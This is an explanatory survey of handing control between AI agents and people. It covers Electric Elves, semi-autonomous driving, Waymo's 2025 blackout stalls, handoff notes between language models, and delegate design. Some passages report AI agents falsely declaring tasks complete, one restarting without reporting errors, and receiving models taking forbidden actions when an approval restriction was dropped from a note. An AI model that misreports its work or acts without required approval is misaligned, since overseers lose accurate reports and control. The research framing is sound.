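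The model also implies that an agent should sometimes wait indefinitely. If each minute of delay always subtracts 0.3 in the example, another minute of waiting is always worth 0.4, so the agent never has a reason to take the decision back. Scerri and colleagues prove a general version of this for cases where the loss per minute of delay doesn't grow and the chance of a reply stays constant. The second condition is doubtful for real people, since someone who hasn't answered for an hour is probably less likely to answer in the next minute than she was at the start.

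Friday can buy time by postponing the meeting. Suppose it does this after 4 minutes, which brings the penalty for another minute's delay back to zero. It is then in the same position as at the start, when asking was worth 0.70 more than deciding alone, so postponing is worthwhile if its own penalty is less than 0.70. The researchers found that postponing helps most when the chance of a reply is neither very low nor very high. If the chance is low, the user probably won't answer in the extra time either, and if it is high, she would soon have answered anyway.

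If each postponement carries a penalty of 0.5, the same reasoning leads the agent to postpone again 4 minutes later, and then again. It could easily postpone a meeting 50 times. People find each further postponement more annoying, so the penalty should rise each time. The later version of Friday took the number of earlier postponements into account and in effect could not make a fourth.

### Electric Elves in daily use

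The later version used a Markov decision process of about 2,800 states to plan its strategy for each meeting. The states included the user's location, the time until the meeting and any reply. Users could also add their own rules, such as forbidding Friday to move meetings to lunchtime or requiring it to ask them in certain situations.

The best strategy depended heavily on where the user was. When she was in her office and an active participant in a small meeting, the researchers calculated a value of 14.8 if Friday decided alone, 41.9 if it asked her and later took the decision back, and −277 if it asked and waited indefinitely. When she was away from the department and a passive participant in a large meeting, asking first had a value of 14.6, the same as deciding alone, because she was unlikely to answer in time. Adding a postponement lowered the value to 7.7 because the delay would inconvenience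 many people for little benefit.

Ten people used the system heavily between June and December 2000, and the assistants monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half of the meetings were delayed, and the assistant usually made at least half of those delays on its own. None of the serious mistakes happened again, and the remaining mistakes were typically minor, such as asking the user a few minutes too early.

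This is a good record for seven months of real use, but there was no comparison group, and the users included all three researchers. Users also adapted to the assistants. Some arrived a minute or two early so that Friday wouldn't treat them as late and delay the meeting. There may therefore have been few errors partly because users learned to avoid them.

Planning a different strategy each time wasn't always necessary. Friday also ran auctions to choose who would present at research meetings, and it had to decide when to stop waiting for bids. Conditions hardly changed from one auction to the next, so the researchers tried replacing the planner with three lines of code that waited for human input and then let the agent decide. On records of three past auctions, this program closed the bidding at about the same time as the planner. In one auction, the program closed it with 26 per cent of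 the time remaining and the planner with 25 per cent.

In a separate simulation, Scerri and colleagues generated random groups of 3 to 25 possible decision-makers with different abilities and response times. The best strategy involved more than one transfer of control in 70 per cent of cases. When delay did very little harm, the agent usually did best to give the decision to the most capable party and wait. When delay did a great deal of harm, it usually did best to give that party a brief chance and then decide itself. Longer sequences of transfers were most useful when the harm from delay was moderate.

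### Keeping a capable driver in control

A meeting can start late, but a moving car needs a driver the whole time. Wray, Pineda and Zilberstein (2016), in *Hierarchical Approach to Transfer of Control in Semi-Autonomous Systems*, modelled this case. In their *semi-autonomous system*, exactly one party is in control at any moment, and an attempt to transfer control can fail. The state records who is in control, and each action includes a choice of who should be in control next. If party $d$ takes action $a$ while asking party $\hat d$ to take over, the probability of reaching state $s'$ with party $d'$ in control is

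$$T_d(s,a,s')\;\rho(d'\mid s,d,\hat d)$$

The first factor describes how $d$ drives, and the second gives the chance that each party ends up in control. So if the car prompts the driver to take over and she doesn't respond, the car is still driving when it reaches the next stretch of road.

The researchers list which parties are able to drive in each state. A state is *live* if the party in control is one of them. They call a policy *strong* if it guarantees that the system stays in live states. For example, suppose a car can drive itself only on well-mapped roads. A strong policy never lets it enter an unmapped road unless the human has already taken over. The previous section's penalties would allow a small chance of the car entering without a human in control if the alternatives were bad enough, but a strong policy rules this out.

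To plan a route, the car therefore has to estimate how likely the driver is to take over in time. Suppose the short route takes 10 minutes but includes an unmapped road that only the human can drive, and a longer route takes 14 minutes with the car in control throughout. If the driver doesn't take over before the unmapped road, the car pulls over, which adds 30 minutes. With a 90 per cent chance that the driver takes over in time, the short route takes 10 + 0.1 × 30 = 13 minutes on average, so the car should choose it. With an 80 per cent chance, the average is 16 minutes, and the longer route is better.

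A separate model handles the transfer. It is a *partially observable* Markov decision process, in which the program can't see the full state and has to estimate the hidden part from noisy signals. Here, the hidden part is the driver's condition, such as whether she is distracted. The state also includes the time remaining and the last message the car sent. At each step, the car can send another message or abort the transfer. More messages make a response more likely but annoy the driver.

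Suppose the car initially estimates a 50 per cent chance that the driver is attentive, and its camera then classifies her eyes as on the road. If the camera does this 80 per cent of the time when she is attentive and 30 per cent when she is distracted, the probability that she is attentive rises to 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.15), or about 73 per cent. The car can use this estimate to decide whether to send a more insistent message.

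Starting earlier leaves time for more messages. If each message has an independent 50 per cent chance of getting the driver to take over, two messages succeed 75 per cent of the time and three succeed 87.5 per cent. In the route example, the average time on the short route is 17.5 minutes with two messages and 13.75 with three, so having time for a third message makes the short route the better choice. Real messages are unlikely to be independent, because a driver who has slept through two may well sleep through a third.

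Wray and colleagues tested the route planner on street maps of 10 cities and report that the human and the car benefited from working together. The maps make the road networks realistic but contain no data on how drivers respond to messages, so the test is better evidence about the planning than about the transfers.

The safety guarantee depends on two strong assumptions. The first is that the car can always abort a transfer safely by pulling over, which is not possible on every road. The second is that the human is always able to drive. In this model, distraction can prevent her from taking control, but she always drives competently once she has it.

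A designer can also reduce how often the car depends on a transfer. Wray's (2019) dissertation, *Abstractions in Reasoning for Long-Term Autonomy*, describes a route planner that accepts a somewhat longer journey if the car can drive more of it autonomously.

### Readiness changes the error rate

A driver who has just taken control may not yet know what is around the car. Her *readiness* is how well she can act at the moment of transfer. If it is low, her error rate depends on when and how the hand-off happens as well as on the road.

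Suppose a human driver normally has a 0.5 per cent chance of error at each step, but a 10 per cent chance at the first step after an unexpected takeover. Her error rate then halves at each step until it is back to normal. The agent's error rate is 5 per cent on a difficult stretch, and every error does 100 units of harm. If the stretch lasts three steps, the expected harm is 15 if the agent stays in control and 10 + 5 + 2.5 = 17.5 if it hands over, so the agent should keep driving even though the human is normally ten times as reliable. If the stretch lasts four steps, the figures are 20 and 18.75, so handing over is slightly better.

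Now suppose the car warns her two steps in advance, and she recovers just as quickly while the agent is still driving. She then takes over with an error rate of 2.5 per cent, and the total loss over the three difficult steps is about 4.4. With the warning, handing over is clearly the best choice, though the road and both drivers are the same.

The agent can give this warning only if it can predict the difficulty. The failure detector LM-X, described earlier, gave an average of 1.54 seconds' warning before a robot failed. At 30 metres per second, a car travels about 46 metres in that time. Another program might use such a short warning, but a distracted person would have very little time to respond. If the agent has a blind spot for ambulances, it may give no warning at all.

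*Modeling Cascading Driver Interventions in Partially Automated Traffic* (2025) separates voluntary takeovers from those the car requires because conditions exceed what it was designed for. In a required takeover, the driver has to resume control promptly, even though she may have had no reason to prepare and the road is likely to be difficult at that moment. Records of voluntary takeovers could therefore make drivers look more ready than they would be in an emergency.

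*Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) predicts how a person drives just after a takeover, using a partially observable Markov decision process with the driver as the decision-maker. The model changes the rewards she pursues to reflect her reaction to an approaching danger. It also adds noise to what she perceives, which can give her a temporary blind spot, and a delay between her decision and its effect on the car, which can cause execution errors. A clearer display might help with the blind spot, but only an earlier transfer would help with the execution errors.

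Designers can include readiness in the planning methods from the previous section by adding variables to the state, such as how long the human has been in control and how much warning she had. The dynamic program can then account for how an early hand-off makes her more reliable later, or how frequent switching never gives her time to settle. This makes the state space much larger, and the designer needs data on how each driver recovers.

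The waiting rule needs a similar correction. Its gain term should use the quality of the decision the human would make at the moment she answers. If a driver presses a button to take control after one second but needs five seconds to understand the traffic, then without this correction the car would treat her as ready four seconds too soon.

Another option is to keep the driver ready before she has to take over. *Maintaining driver attentiveness in shared-control autonomous driving* (2021) presents Safe-SCAD, a control loop that monitors the driver's state and is designed to keep her attentive enough to take over. The researchers contrast this with systems that require attention but do nothing to maintain it. They checked the design with probabilistic model checking, which calculates how likely each outcome is across every behaviour the model allows, including rare cases that a road test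 might miss. However, the results are only as accurate as the model of the driver, and the design assumes that suitable sensors can estimate her state.

Ríos Insua, Caballero and Naveiro (2021), in *Managing driving modes in automated driving systems*, monitor both the driver and the environment to decide which driving mode to use. They wrote that, for decades to come, cars would need drivers who could take over. Some cars now carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, but they still call on people for help, and a few people may have to answer many cars.

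### Many cars and few people

Suppose ten remote operators each take 30 seconds to answer a request. Together they can answer 20 a minute. If 800 cars each have a 1 per cent chance of asking for help in a given minute, the operators receive 8 requests a minute on average. If the cars ask independently, more than 20 requests will arrive in far fewer than one minute in a thousand, so the operators appear to have plenty of spare capacity.

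This changes if many cars request help at the same time. Cars that run the same software are likely to need help with the same situations. If a power cut raises the rate to 25 requests a minute, the backlog grows by 5 every minute. After 20 minutes, 100 requests are waiting. A new one has to wait 5 minutes for an answer, so most cars effectively have no operator, even though one could answer any single car within seconds.

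This happened to Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, when a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco on 20 December 2025. Waymo (2026) explained in a filing to the state's public utilities commission that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. The car hands over only that decision, not the driving, and waits until somebody answers.

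Some traffic lights were already out at noon, but Waymo reported no notable problems for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above the usual level and answers slowed. Some cars stood still at dark intersections and added to the congestion. At about 5:55 p.m., the company suspended its taxi service and sped up its efforts to park the cars or recall them to depots.

Waymo counted 829 cars in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., and 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. In over 96 per cent of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, staff or others had to retrieve it manually. Waymo points out that the total includes stops caused by ordinary traffic and by congestion from the outage, so it overstates how many stops were spent waiting for an answer. The SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled. That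 can't be right if only 829 were in the area, so it probably counted stops as cars.

According to the SFCTA's account of a city hearing in March 2026, at least three stopped Waymo cars got in the way of emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the electrical substation that had caused the power cut. The surge also made Waymo slower to answer its telephone line for emergency crews, so crews trying to clear the road had trouble reaching the company.

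The cars behaved much like the first version of Friday, which asked and then waited with no time limit. This is sensible when answers come within seconds. Suppose a confirmation makes crossing an intersection better by 1, because it prevents some mistakes, and each minute of delay makes it worse by 0.5. If the average reply takes 10 seconds, waiting gains an average of 6 per minute, which is more than the 0.5 lost to delay, so the car should wait. If the average reply takes 5 minutes, waiting gains only 0.2 per minute, and the car should cross by itself or pull out of the way.

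It is harder to judge whether the cars could have crossed safely by themselves. Waymo said in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its first account of the outage, that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day. It did not say how many crossings followed a remote confirmation, so the figure doesn't show how well the cars would have done without one.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. The timeline partly supports him, since nearly an hour passed between the surge in requests and the suspension of the service. But the system was also designed to make each car wait indefinitely, which turned a staff shortage into blocked intersections.

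### Reducing the surge

A sudden rise in requests from Waymo's cars about dark traffic lights now triggers an internal alert, so staff can react sooner. The company can also now mark a region as having a power cut. This gives the cars there more information about why the lights are out, so they send fewer requests for confirmation.

Under the waiting rule, the marker leaves less to gain from asking a human because it improves the car's own decision. One person can provide the marker to hundreds of cars at once, which takes far less time than answering each car separately. The marker also removes some of the checks that Waymo introduced as a precaution, so the company needs to know that its cars make few mistakes at dark intersections without them. Waymo's account of these changes doesn't include test results.

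At the hearing, Waymo said it had also set up a form of triage to decide which problems to deal with first. A standard result about queues suggests how to do this when all the requests have already arrived and each car's delay does a constant amount of harm per minute. The operator should divide each car's harm per minute by the time she needs to answer its request, and start with the highest result. Suppose one car is blocking an ambulance, which does 20 units of harm per minute, and needs 2 minutes of her time. Another is holding up ordinary traffic, which does 1 unit of harm per minute, and needs half a minute. The ratios are 10 and 2, so she should start with the car blocking the ambulance. The total harm from delay is then 42.5 units, compared with 50.5 if she starts with the quicker request.

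Cars may also depend on each other. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law and policy, pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. The operator might then have to move one car before she can free the next, which is difficult if the system treats every car as independent. A car will also wait too long if it calculates only its own delay and not the delay to the cars behind it.

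Takeovers in ordinary traffic can spread in a similar way. *Modeling Cascading Driver Interventions in Partially Automated Traffic* models chain reactions in which one driver's takeover leads to takeovers in other cars. If each takeover causes 0.5 more on average, every initial takeover leads to an average of 2 in total, including the first. If each causes 0.9 more, the total is 10. A designer who estimates the need for human help from isolated cars would miss these additional takeovers.

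More staff would have shortened Waymo's queue, but it is hard to say how many the company needed because it declined to tell the city how many remote operators it has for its fleet. More staff also wouldn't help a car that has lost its connection, and the power cut disrupted mobile phone networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). A car without a signal can't ask for confirmation or be told that its region has lost power, so it needs its own rule for when to stop waiting, and a safe way to get out of the road if it can't decide alone.

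## What must be passed on with control

Even a person who responds at once to a request to take over has to continue work she did not start. She can see a half-completed form or an edited file, but not what the agent has already tried or which rules it was following. How much of this she learns affects whether the hand-off is worth making.

A short note explaining the situation can change whether the agent should hand over control. Suppose an error does 100 units of harm and the agent has a 6 per cent chance of making one, so its expected loss is 6. A person who understands the situation has a 1 per cent chance of error, and taking up her attention adds a loss of 2, so handing over has an expected loss of 3. Without the note, she might need time worth another 3 units to work out what has happened and still have a 3 per cent chance of error. The expected loss of handing over is then 8, and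 the agent should keep control.

How much an agent has to explain also depends on when it hands over control, from little between two bookings to a lot halfway through a booking that has just failed.

### Four things to pass on

The receiver of a half-finished task needs to know:

- the current state, including anything that is still in progress
- what the agent has tried and what happened
- the constraints still in force, such as an approval that nobody has given yet
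- the reason for the transfer

The person taking over needs to know why the agent stopped so she can tell what to check. If it isn't allowed to enter card details, she only has to decide whether to pay, but if it stopped because the price jumped, she has to find out why.

Xu's monitor handed tasks to people when an agent got stuck. Xu proposed passing on the conversation, the original request, partial results and the state at the moment of failure, with a summary of what the agent was attempting and what triggered the transfer. This list has no separate entry for constraints, so the receiver would have to find them in the conversation.

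Hospitals use standard forms for the same purpose when one shift takes over from another. *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (Bishop, Stull and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that two of these forms, I-PASS and SBAR, reduced medical errors. But whoever fills in the form still has to remember what belongs in it.

To see what people leave out or get wrong, the researchers had 13 students run errands for five patients in a ten-minute computer game, with a memory task in the middle. Each student then had five minutes to write a report for a successor who had never seen the game. The game's log recorded where the students went and what they carried, but not what the patients told them.

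The researchers scored each report by estimating how much searching it would leave to a successor and how much effort its false statements would waste, counting false statements three times. Lower scores are better. The students' own reports had a median score of 1,151, and reports generated from the log alone scored 275. The score was 370 when a program matched the two sources and flagged contradictions before a language model wrote the report, and 773 when the same model received both sources directly.

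Adding the students' accounts to the log preserved more useful information than using the log alone, but it also brought in false statements, so the log alone had the best median score. The reports also contained advice about strategy, which the scoring didn't credit. Nobody continued the games, and the language model was GPT-4.1 mini, which is small and now old. Still, the result suggests taking the current state from a log where possible and using the outgoing party's account for what the log can't record.

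### Continuing another model's work

Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026), in *The Handoff Tax*, studied transfers between language models, with no human receiver. The models worked on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software repair problems with tests. One pair was Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and the stronger, more expensive Opus 4.7. The other was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and the stronger Sol. In each pair, either model could start, and the other took over at one of seven points.

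The receiver always inherited the edited files. The researchers varied whether it also got the full record of the first model's work, a summary by the first model, a summary it wrote itself from the record, or only a message that a previous agent had worked on the task. The table shows the percentage of problems solved. Each column covers only tasks that lasted long enough for a switch, so the models' scores when working alone vary between columns.

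| What the receiver got | Haiku to Opus | Luna to Sol | Opus to Haiku | Sol to Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files and full record | 69.2 | 67.5 | 65.6 | 81.0 |
| Files and outgoing model's summary | 71.8 | 68.8 | 66.8 | 79.8 |
| Files and own summary | 69.6 | 68.8 | 63.7 | 80.4 |
| Files only | 72.4 | 79.7 | 60.9 | 75.4 |
| *Weaker model alone* | 60.7 | 58.7 | 54.6 | 63.6 |
| *Stronger model alone* | 79.2 | 83.7 | 75.8 | 85.8 |

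The stronger models did best without the weaker model's record, while the weaker models did worst without the stronger model's record. This is probably because a weak model's record contains wrong turns that the receiver follows, while a strong model's record contains reasoning that the receiver couldn't have produced. With only one run of each task per condition, the small differences between the two kinds of summary may be due to chance.

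Sometimes it was better to pass on nothing. When Opus continued from Haiku's full record, the average cost was $1.61 per task. The researchers calculated that discarding Haiku's work and giving Opus the original task would have cost $0.90, including the cost of Haiku's work, and would have solved as many problems as Opus alone.

*Handoff Debt* (KC and Budathoki, 2026) reports a different result with models of more similar size. The researchers interrupted a Qwen model at 181 points across 75 programming tasks, and another copy of Qwen, or a Gemma or Devstral model, took over. When Qwen took over from Qwen, it solved 46.4 per cent of tasks with the files alone and 50.8 to 52.5 per cent with a record or notes. Effort changed much more, with the median number of actions and tool responses falling from 99 with the files alone to 41 with the full record and 53 to 55 with notes.

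Without a record, the receivers had to repeat tests and work out why files had changed. Taking over took the most steps just after the first model had seen a test fail and begun to respond. At that point, Qwen needed a median of 122 steps with the files alone. An agent should therefore either hand over before it starts a repair or explain the failure in its note.

The two studies differ on whether a full record helps a receiver succeed. One reason may be that KC and Budathoki's receivers were not much stronger than the model they replaced, so its mistakes were less likely to hold them back. KC and Budathoki also instructed the receiver to treat the notes as historical evidence and check them. In Ganz and colleagues' full-record condition, the receiver wasn't told that another model had done the earlier work. But their summaries mentioned a previous agent, and the stronger models gained little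 from them, so a warning about the source may not be enough.

### When a requirement becomes a suggestion

Notes can also mention a rule without making clear that it is binding. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, give an example in which an agent has to send a document to an outside company before a deadline. A reviewing model correctly finds that security approval is missing, so nobody may send the document yet. But the note to the next model describes the approval as a formality to complete afterwards. That model acknowledges the missing approval and asks to send the document anyway.

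This study also involved only language models. It covered 1,296 episodes with invented office tasks, and in every one the reviewer had correctly identified the restriction. When the note carried the restriction over directly, no receiver chose a forbidden action. When the note left the missing approval to the next agent, the restriction was no longer binding in 76.7 per cent of notes, and receivers chose a forbidden action in 60.8 per cent of episodes. After several rounds of summarising, 97.2 per cent of notes had lost the restriction, but only 31.9 per cent of episodes ended in a forbidden action. Checking only the final action can therefore miss a damaged note, since such a note doesn't always lead to a forbidden action.

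One study describes a restriction with four fields: an instruction to stop, the condition that would lift it, the person who can grant that, and what to do in the meantime. The study tested these fields by giving each of 64 notes, most of them damaged, to two receivers, then repeating the test with repaired versions.

| Change | Receiver recognised the restriction | Receiver chose a forbidden action |
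|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 85.2% |
| All four fields added | 99.2% | 0.0% |
| All except the instruction to stop | 40.6% | 7.0% |
| All except the condition | 90.6% | 0.0% |
| All except the responsible person | 92.2% | 0.0% |
| All except the alternative | 91.4% | 0.0% |
| Note unchanged, receiver told to check authorisation | 77.3% | 1.6% |

The instruction to stop accounted for most of the reduction in forbidden actions. In a separate test, adding it alone cut the rate from 81.2 per cent to zero, while adding only the missing condition left it at 73.4 per cent. The other fields matter because a receiver who knows only that she must stop doesn't know how to resume the task.

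Telling the receiver to check authorisation worked almost as well as repairing the note, but it left the note damaged, so the problem returns if the receiver passes the note to someone who hasn't been given that instruction.

These rates don't measure how often ordinary notes fail, because the researchers deliberately applied pressures such as deadlines and appeals to precedent. The receivers also could not see the full policy, and their instructions were to treat the note as authoritative and not let mere caveats stop them.

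### Which findings apply to people

Restrictions should also get lost when the receiver is human, because the loss happens before anyone reads the note. The rate of forbidden actions may differ, however. A person may know the company's rules or call a colleague, which the models in the experiment could not do, but she may also be in a hurry and glad to read that approval is a formality.

Like a model, a person who receives only the edited files will probably have to spend effort rediscovering what the agent tried, because she can't tell from them which tests failed. But a full record is harder for her to use than for a model. In KC and Budathoki's study, the model's opening instructions had a median length of 87,000 characters with the full record and about 10,000 with notes. At six characters a word and 240 words a minute, a person would need about an hour to read the version with the full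 record and about seven minutes to read the one with notes. A short note with a link to the record is probably the best format for her.

The dollar costs don't carry over to a human receiver, because a model has to process the inherited record again at each step and a person doesn't. It's unclear whether a person should get the agent's reasoning. It can mislead people, as in the nursing study described earlier, where an AI's most misleading predictions made assessments much worse. But Ganz and colleagues' rule that a stronger receiver does better without the record is hard to apply here, because the human and the agent are each stronger in different situations. A reasonable compromise is to give the person the facts and constraints first and the agent's interpretation only on request, though none of these studies tested that with people.

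### Working at the same time

In some tasks, control doesn't have to pass all at once. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together*, studied professional designers who shared a canvas with an AI agent in the design program Figma. The designers gave spoken instructions and watched the agent build web pages step by step. They could edit the canvas while the agent worked.

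In the first study, with 10 designers, the agent could not distinguish the designers' edits from its own. It sometimes misread or reversed their changes, and designers who experienced this stopped intervening. A second version, CLEO, tracked who had changed what. In the second study, 12 designers with an average of 4.2 years of experience used CLEO for two tasks, one with set requirements and one open-ended. Afterwards they watched recordings of their sessions and explained their choices.

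The researchers divided the sessions into 255 turns, each covering the agent's work on one request. A turn could include several kinds of behaviour.

| What the designer did while the agent worked | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| Watched | 70.2% |
| Turned to other work | 69.4% |
| Worked alongside the agent | 33.7% |
| Gave further instructions or a new task | 26.7% |
| Stopped the agent | 7.1% |

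Designers left the agent alone when they knew what it could do and had more important work of their own. If they didn't know what it could do, they watched, sometimes until it had finished. They stepped in when its work was poor (15.3 per cent of turns) or when it had misunderstood the task (10.6 per cent), but also when they wanted to see or use a result early (14.5 per cent) or refine details (9.8 per cent). A hand-off policy based only on errors would not cover the last two reasons.

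When designers took over, they usually did only part of the task themselves. They might finish a section the agent hadn't reached yet, or copy its unfinished work and develop the copy. They stopped the agent when they weren't sure how else to intervene or thought it couldn't do the task.

Son and colleagues turned these findings into a model of how designers decide whether to watch, delegate, instruct, join in or stop the agent. They propose five features for future agents. An agent could show more or less detail about its progress, work out how far an edit should apply, and pause when the user seems about to intervene. It could also let users drag its on-screen figure to show where it should work, and offer help based on past sessions. They have not tested these features. Their study covered 12 people working with one agent, had no comparison group and did not measure whether the designs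 improved, so it cannot show which way of working is best.

### When the agent resumes

The agent also needs to know what the person has changed. Before CLEO starts on a request, it compares the canvas with what it last observed. While working, it keeps separate summaries of its own changes and the designer's. It revises its plan only if her changes conflict with the plan or suggest a new direction. It must still judge how widely a change should apply. If she turns one heading blue, she may want only that heading blue, or all of them.

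Researchers have tested parts of this problem with computer-use agents, which operate programs through the screen as a person would. One part is noticing that the screen has changed. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (2026) attributes 88 of 335 failures to information about the screen that did not match its real state. In *AndroidReality* (2026), some phone agents kept acting on outdated screen positions and then declared the task complete on a screen that had never advanced.

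A check just before acting can help. In *One Step, Four Clocks*, Chen and Wang (2026) tested agents on screens that changed while the agent was deciding what to do. In a task with a moving balloon, updating the planned click before carrying it out raised success from 0 to 100 per cent without changing the agent's response time.

Whoever takes control also needs to remember the original goal. Some agents in *AndroidReality* closed a pop-up correctly but then failed to finish what they had been doing. According to *ResearchGym* (2026), OpenAI's coding program Codex could also start a fresh session after repeated internal failures without reporting an error, and so lose everything it had learned about the task. *Omo* (2026) cites evidence that people's memory for an unfinished goal also fades unless something in their surroundings prompts it, so a person who returns to an agent's work needs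 a reminder too.

The goal may have changed by the time control passes. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) presents a test in which a simulated user adds to, revises or withdraws part of a request while a web agent is working. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026) starts an agent partway through a task, with mistakes already made, and checks whether the agent acknowledges them in its first thought.

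None of these tests has a real person take control, change something and hand it back. *CowPilot* (2025) comes closer. In this browser extension, an agent proposes each step and the user can accept it, reject it or act herself before letting the agent continue. According to Son and colleagues, the agent receives a history of her actions when it resumes. In case studies on five websites, people and the agent together completed 95 per cent of tasks, with people performing 15.2 per cent of the steps. This shows that control can go back and forth successfully, but not how often the agent misread a person's changes. A better test would compare the same agent on the same task with and without human changes, and with and without a record of them.

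### Handing over at the payment page

Suppose an agent is booking a flight from Dublin for a 2 p.m. meeting in central Paris. It has reached the payment page for a €280 flight, but it isn't allowed to enter card details, so it passes control to the traveller. There are four problems:

- The agent tried to book the same flight on another site with travel credit, and the page timed out. That booking may have gone through.
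- The traveller's company requires her manager's approval for flights over €250, and he hasn't replied.
- The payment page includes an insurance option that is already ticked. The agent has noticed it, but the traveller tends to overlook such things.
- The flight lands at 12.30 at Beauvais, which is more than an hour from Paris by coach. The agent treats all Paris airports alike, so it has a blind spot here.

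An alert might read only "Payment needed, please take over." The page shows a reasonable price and a flight that lands before the meeting, so she may well pay. If there is a 30 per cent chance that the first booking went through, paying again without checking has an expected loss of €84 from the duplicate booking alone.

A full note could read:

> The flight on this page costs €280 and lands at Beauvais at 12.30. Insurance is selected. I tried to book the same flight on another site, but the page timed out, so you should check for a confirmation email first. Your manager needs to approve the price before you pay. If he hasn't replied by 6 p.m., you can ask the airline to hold the fare. I stopped because I am not allowed to enter card details.

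| Problem | After the bare alert | After the full note |
|---|---|---|
| Possible double booking | She doesn't know about it | She can check her email |
| Missing approval | She may forget the rule | She knows to wait and whom to ask |
| Insurance | She probably overlooks it | She can untick it |
| Distant airport | Remains unless she notices it | Remains unless she notices it |

The note deals with her blind spot about the insurance because the agent has noticed it. The agent can't warn her about the airport because it doesn't recognise the airport as a problem, but naming Beauvais in the note at least gives her a chance to spot it. If the agent instead wrote that the flight "arrives in Paris in time for the meeting", it would hide the one fact she needed and might discourage her from checking. If she doesn't know where Beauvais is either, they share a blind spot that no summary of the agent's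 work will remove.

The wording about approval matters as well. "Manager's approval to follow" would mention the rule but suggest that she can pay now.

Suppose she does notice that the flight goes to Beauvais and, with her manager's approval, books one to Charles de Gaulle instead. She returns control to the agent to arrange a car and book her flight home. If the agent works from its old plan, it will send the car to Beauvais. If it reads the new confirmation, it will send the car to the right airport, but it may still book her flight home from Beauvais unless she explains why she changed the outbound flight.

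## Who should make the decision

Whoever decides when control should pass has to recognise what kind of situation the pair is in and know how well each party handles that kind of situation. An invented example shows why both are necessary. Suppose a human and an agent share the driving of a car, and a vehicle comes up close behind it 100 times. Five of these vehicles are ambulances and the rest are vans. The agent handles vans perfectly but blocks ambulances, losing 20 points each time. The human recognises ambulances, but any vehicle close behind makes her nervous, and she loses an average of 1.5 points each time. The agent would lose 100 points if it always drove, and the human would lose 150. If she drove only when there was an ambulance, the pair would lose 7.5.

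The result depends on who decides:

- If the agent decides, it can't tell ambulances from vans. Its average loss is 1 and the human's is 1.5, so it always drives, and the pair loses 100.
- If the human decides, she can tell them apart. But if she knows only that the agent does better than her on average, she also lets it drive every time. The pair loses 7.5 only if she knows that the agent fails with ambulances.
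- If a separate program decides, it needs an input that distinguishes ambulances from vans and a record of how both parties did with each.
- If either party may start a transfer, the human can take over for ambulances, but the agent may take control straight back because its average loss is lower.

Humans and AI agents have trouble detecting their own blind spots because they miss the features that would reveal them. Bad results help only a little because, like the risk estimates described earlier, they reflect an average over all the situations that look the same to the human or agent.

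People can sometimes learn about their blind spots from others. A colour-blind driver may know that she confuses certain colours, and she can ask for help with an unfamiliar signal because she can see that there is one. A driver who overlooks cyclists gets no such cue, so even if she knew about the problem, she would have to hand over control on every street where there might be a cyclist.

### When the human decides

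Greenwood and colleagues analyse how to design a machine for a human who chooses when to use it. In their model, a situation is a list of yes-or-no features, and the human and the machine each observe only some of them. A *category* is a set of situations that look the same to one party. With four features, there are 16 possible situations. If each party observes a different two features, each sorts the 16 situations into four categories of four.

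Every situation has a correct action, expressed as a number. For a shopping agent, it could be the highest price the user should pay for an item. The loss is the square of the difference between the number chosen and the correct one. The human observes her category and either chooses a number herself or delegates to the machine, which then chooses based on its own category.

The table shows an example from the paper. The human sees only the row and the machine sees only the column. All 16 situations are equally likely, and each cell gives the correct action.

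| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Human's action | Human's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row A | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 12 | 272 |
| Row B | 0 | 8 | 40 | 0 | 12 | 272 |
| Row C | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Row D | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 12 | 272 |

The human's best action is the average of the row. This is always right in row C, but she loses 272 on average in the other rows. If she always acted herself, her average loss would be 204.

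A designer who ignored the human would have the machine choose the column's average, which is 14, 12, 40 or 10. This gives an average loss of 202, the lowest possible for a machine that sees only the column and works alone. When the human can choose whether to delegate, she keeps row C, where the machine's loss would be 590, and delegates the other rows, where its loss is between 70 and 78. The pair's average loss is then 54.5.

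The pair does much better if the designer leaves row C out of the machine's averages. The human never delegates in row C, but the 40s in that row raise the averages in columns 1, 2 and 4. Without row C, the machine's actions become 5.33, 2.67, 40 and 0, and the pair's average loss falls to 5.3. Alone, this machine would have an average loss of 268, worse than the first machine or the human. A company that tested the two machines without users would therefore release the first, even though the second works better with the human.

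The second machine can't see the row, but it does well because when the human delegates, it can rule out row C, where she would have kept the decision. This also makes it dangerous for a user who delegates differently. A new user who delegated in row C would lose about 1,049 on average, compared with 590 with the first machine.

### Why the best delegate is hard to find

Greenwood and colleagues prove that designing the best delegate amounts to choosing which of the human's categories it should handle. With four categories, there are only 16 possible sets, so a designer can try them all. But if the human can see ten yes-or-no features, she has 1,024 categories, and the number of possible sets has more than 300 digits.

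They also prove that no efficient method finds the best set in every case, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Efficient methods exist for some cases. One is when the correct action is the sum of a part that depends on what the human sees and a part that depends on what the machine sees, and the two vary independently. Another is when one party sees only a few features that the other doesn't.

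A more practical approach is to release a machine, observe when people use it, redesign it for those uses, and repeat. In the example above, this finds the best delegate after one redesign, but it can settle on a poor one. In another example from the paper, the human at first uses the machine in only one of four categories. After the redesigns she uses it in two, but the best delegate would handle neither and would take nearly the opposite actions. In simulations of simpler tasks with independent features, repeated redesign came close to the best result as the number of features grew.

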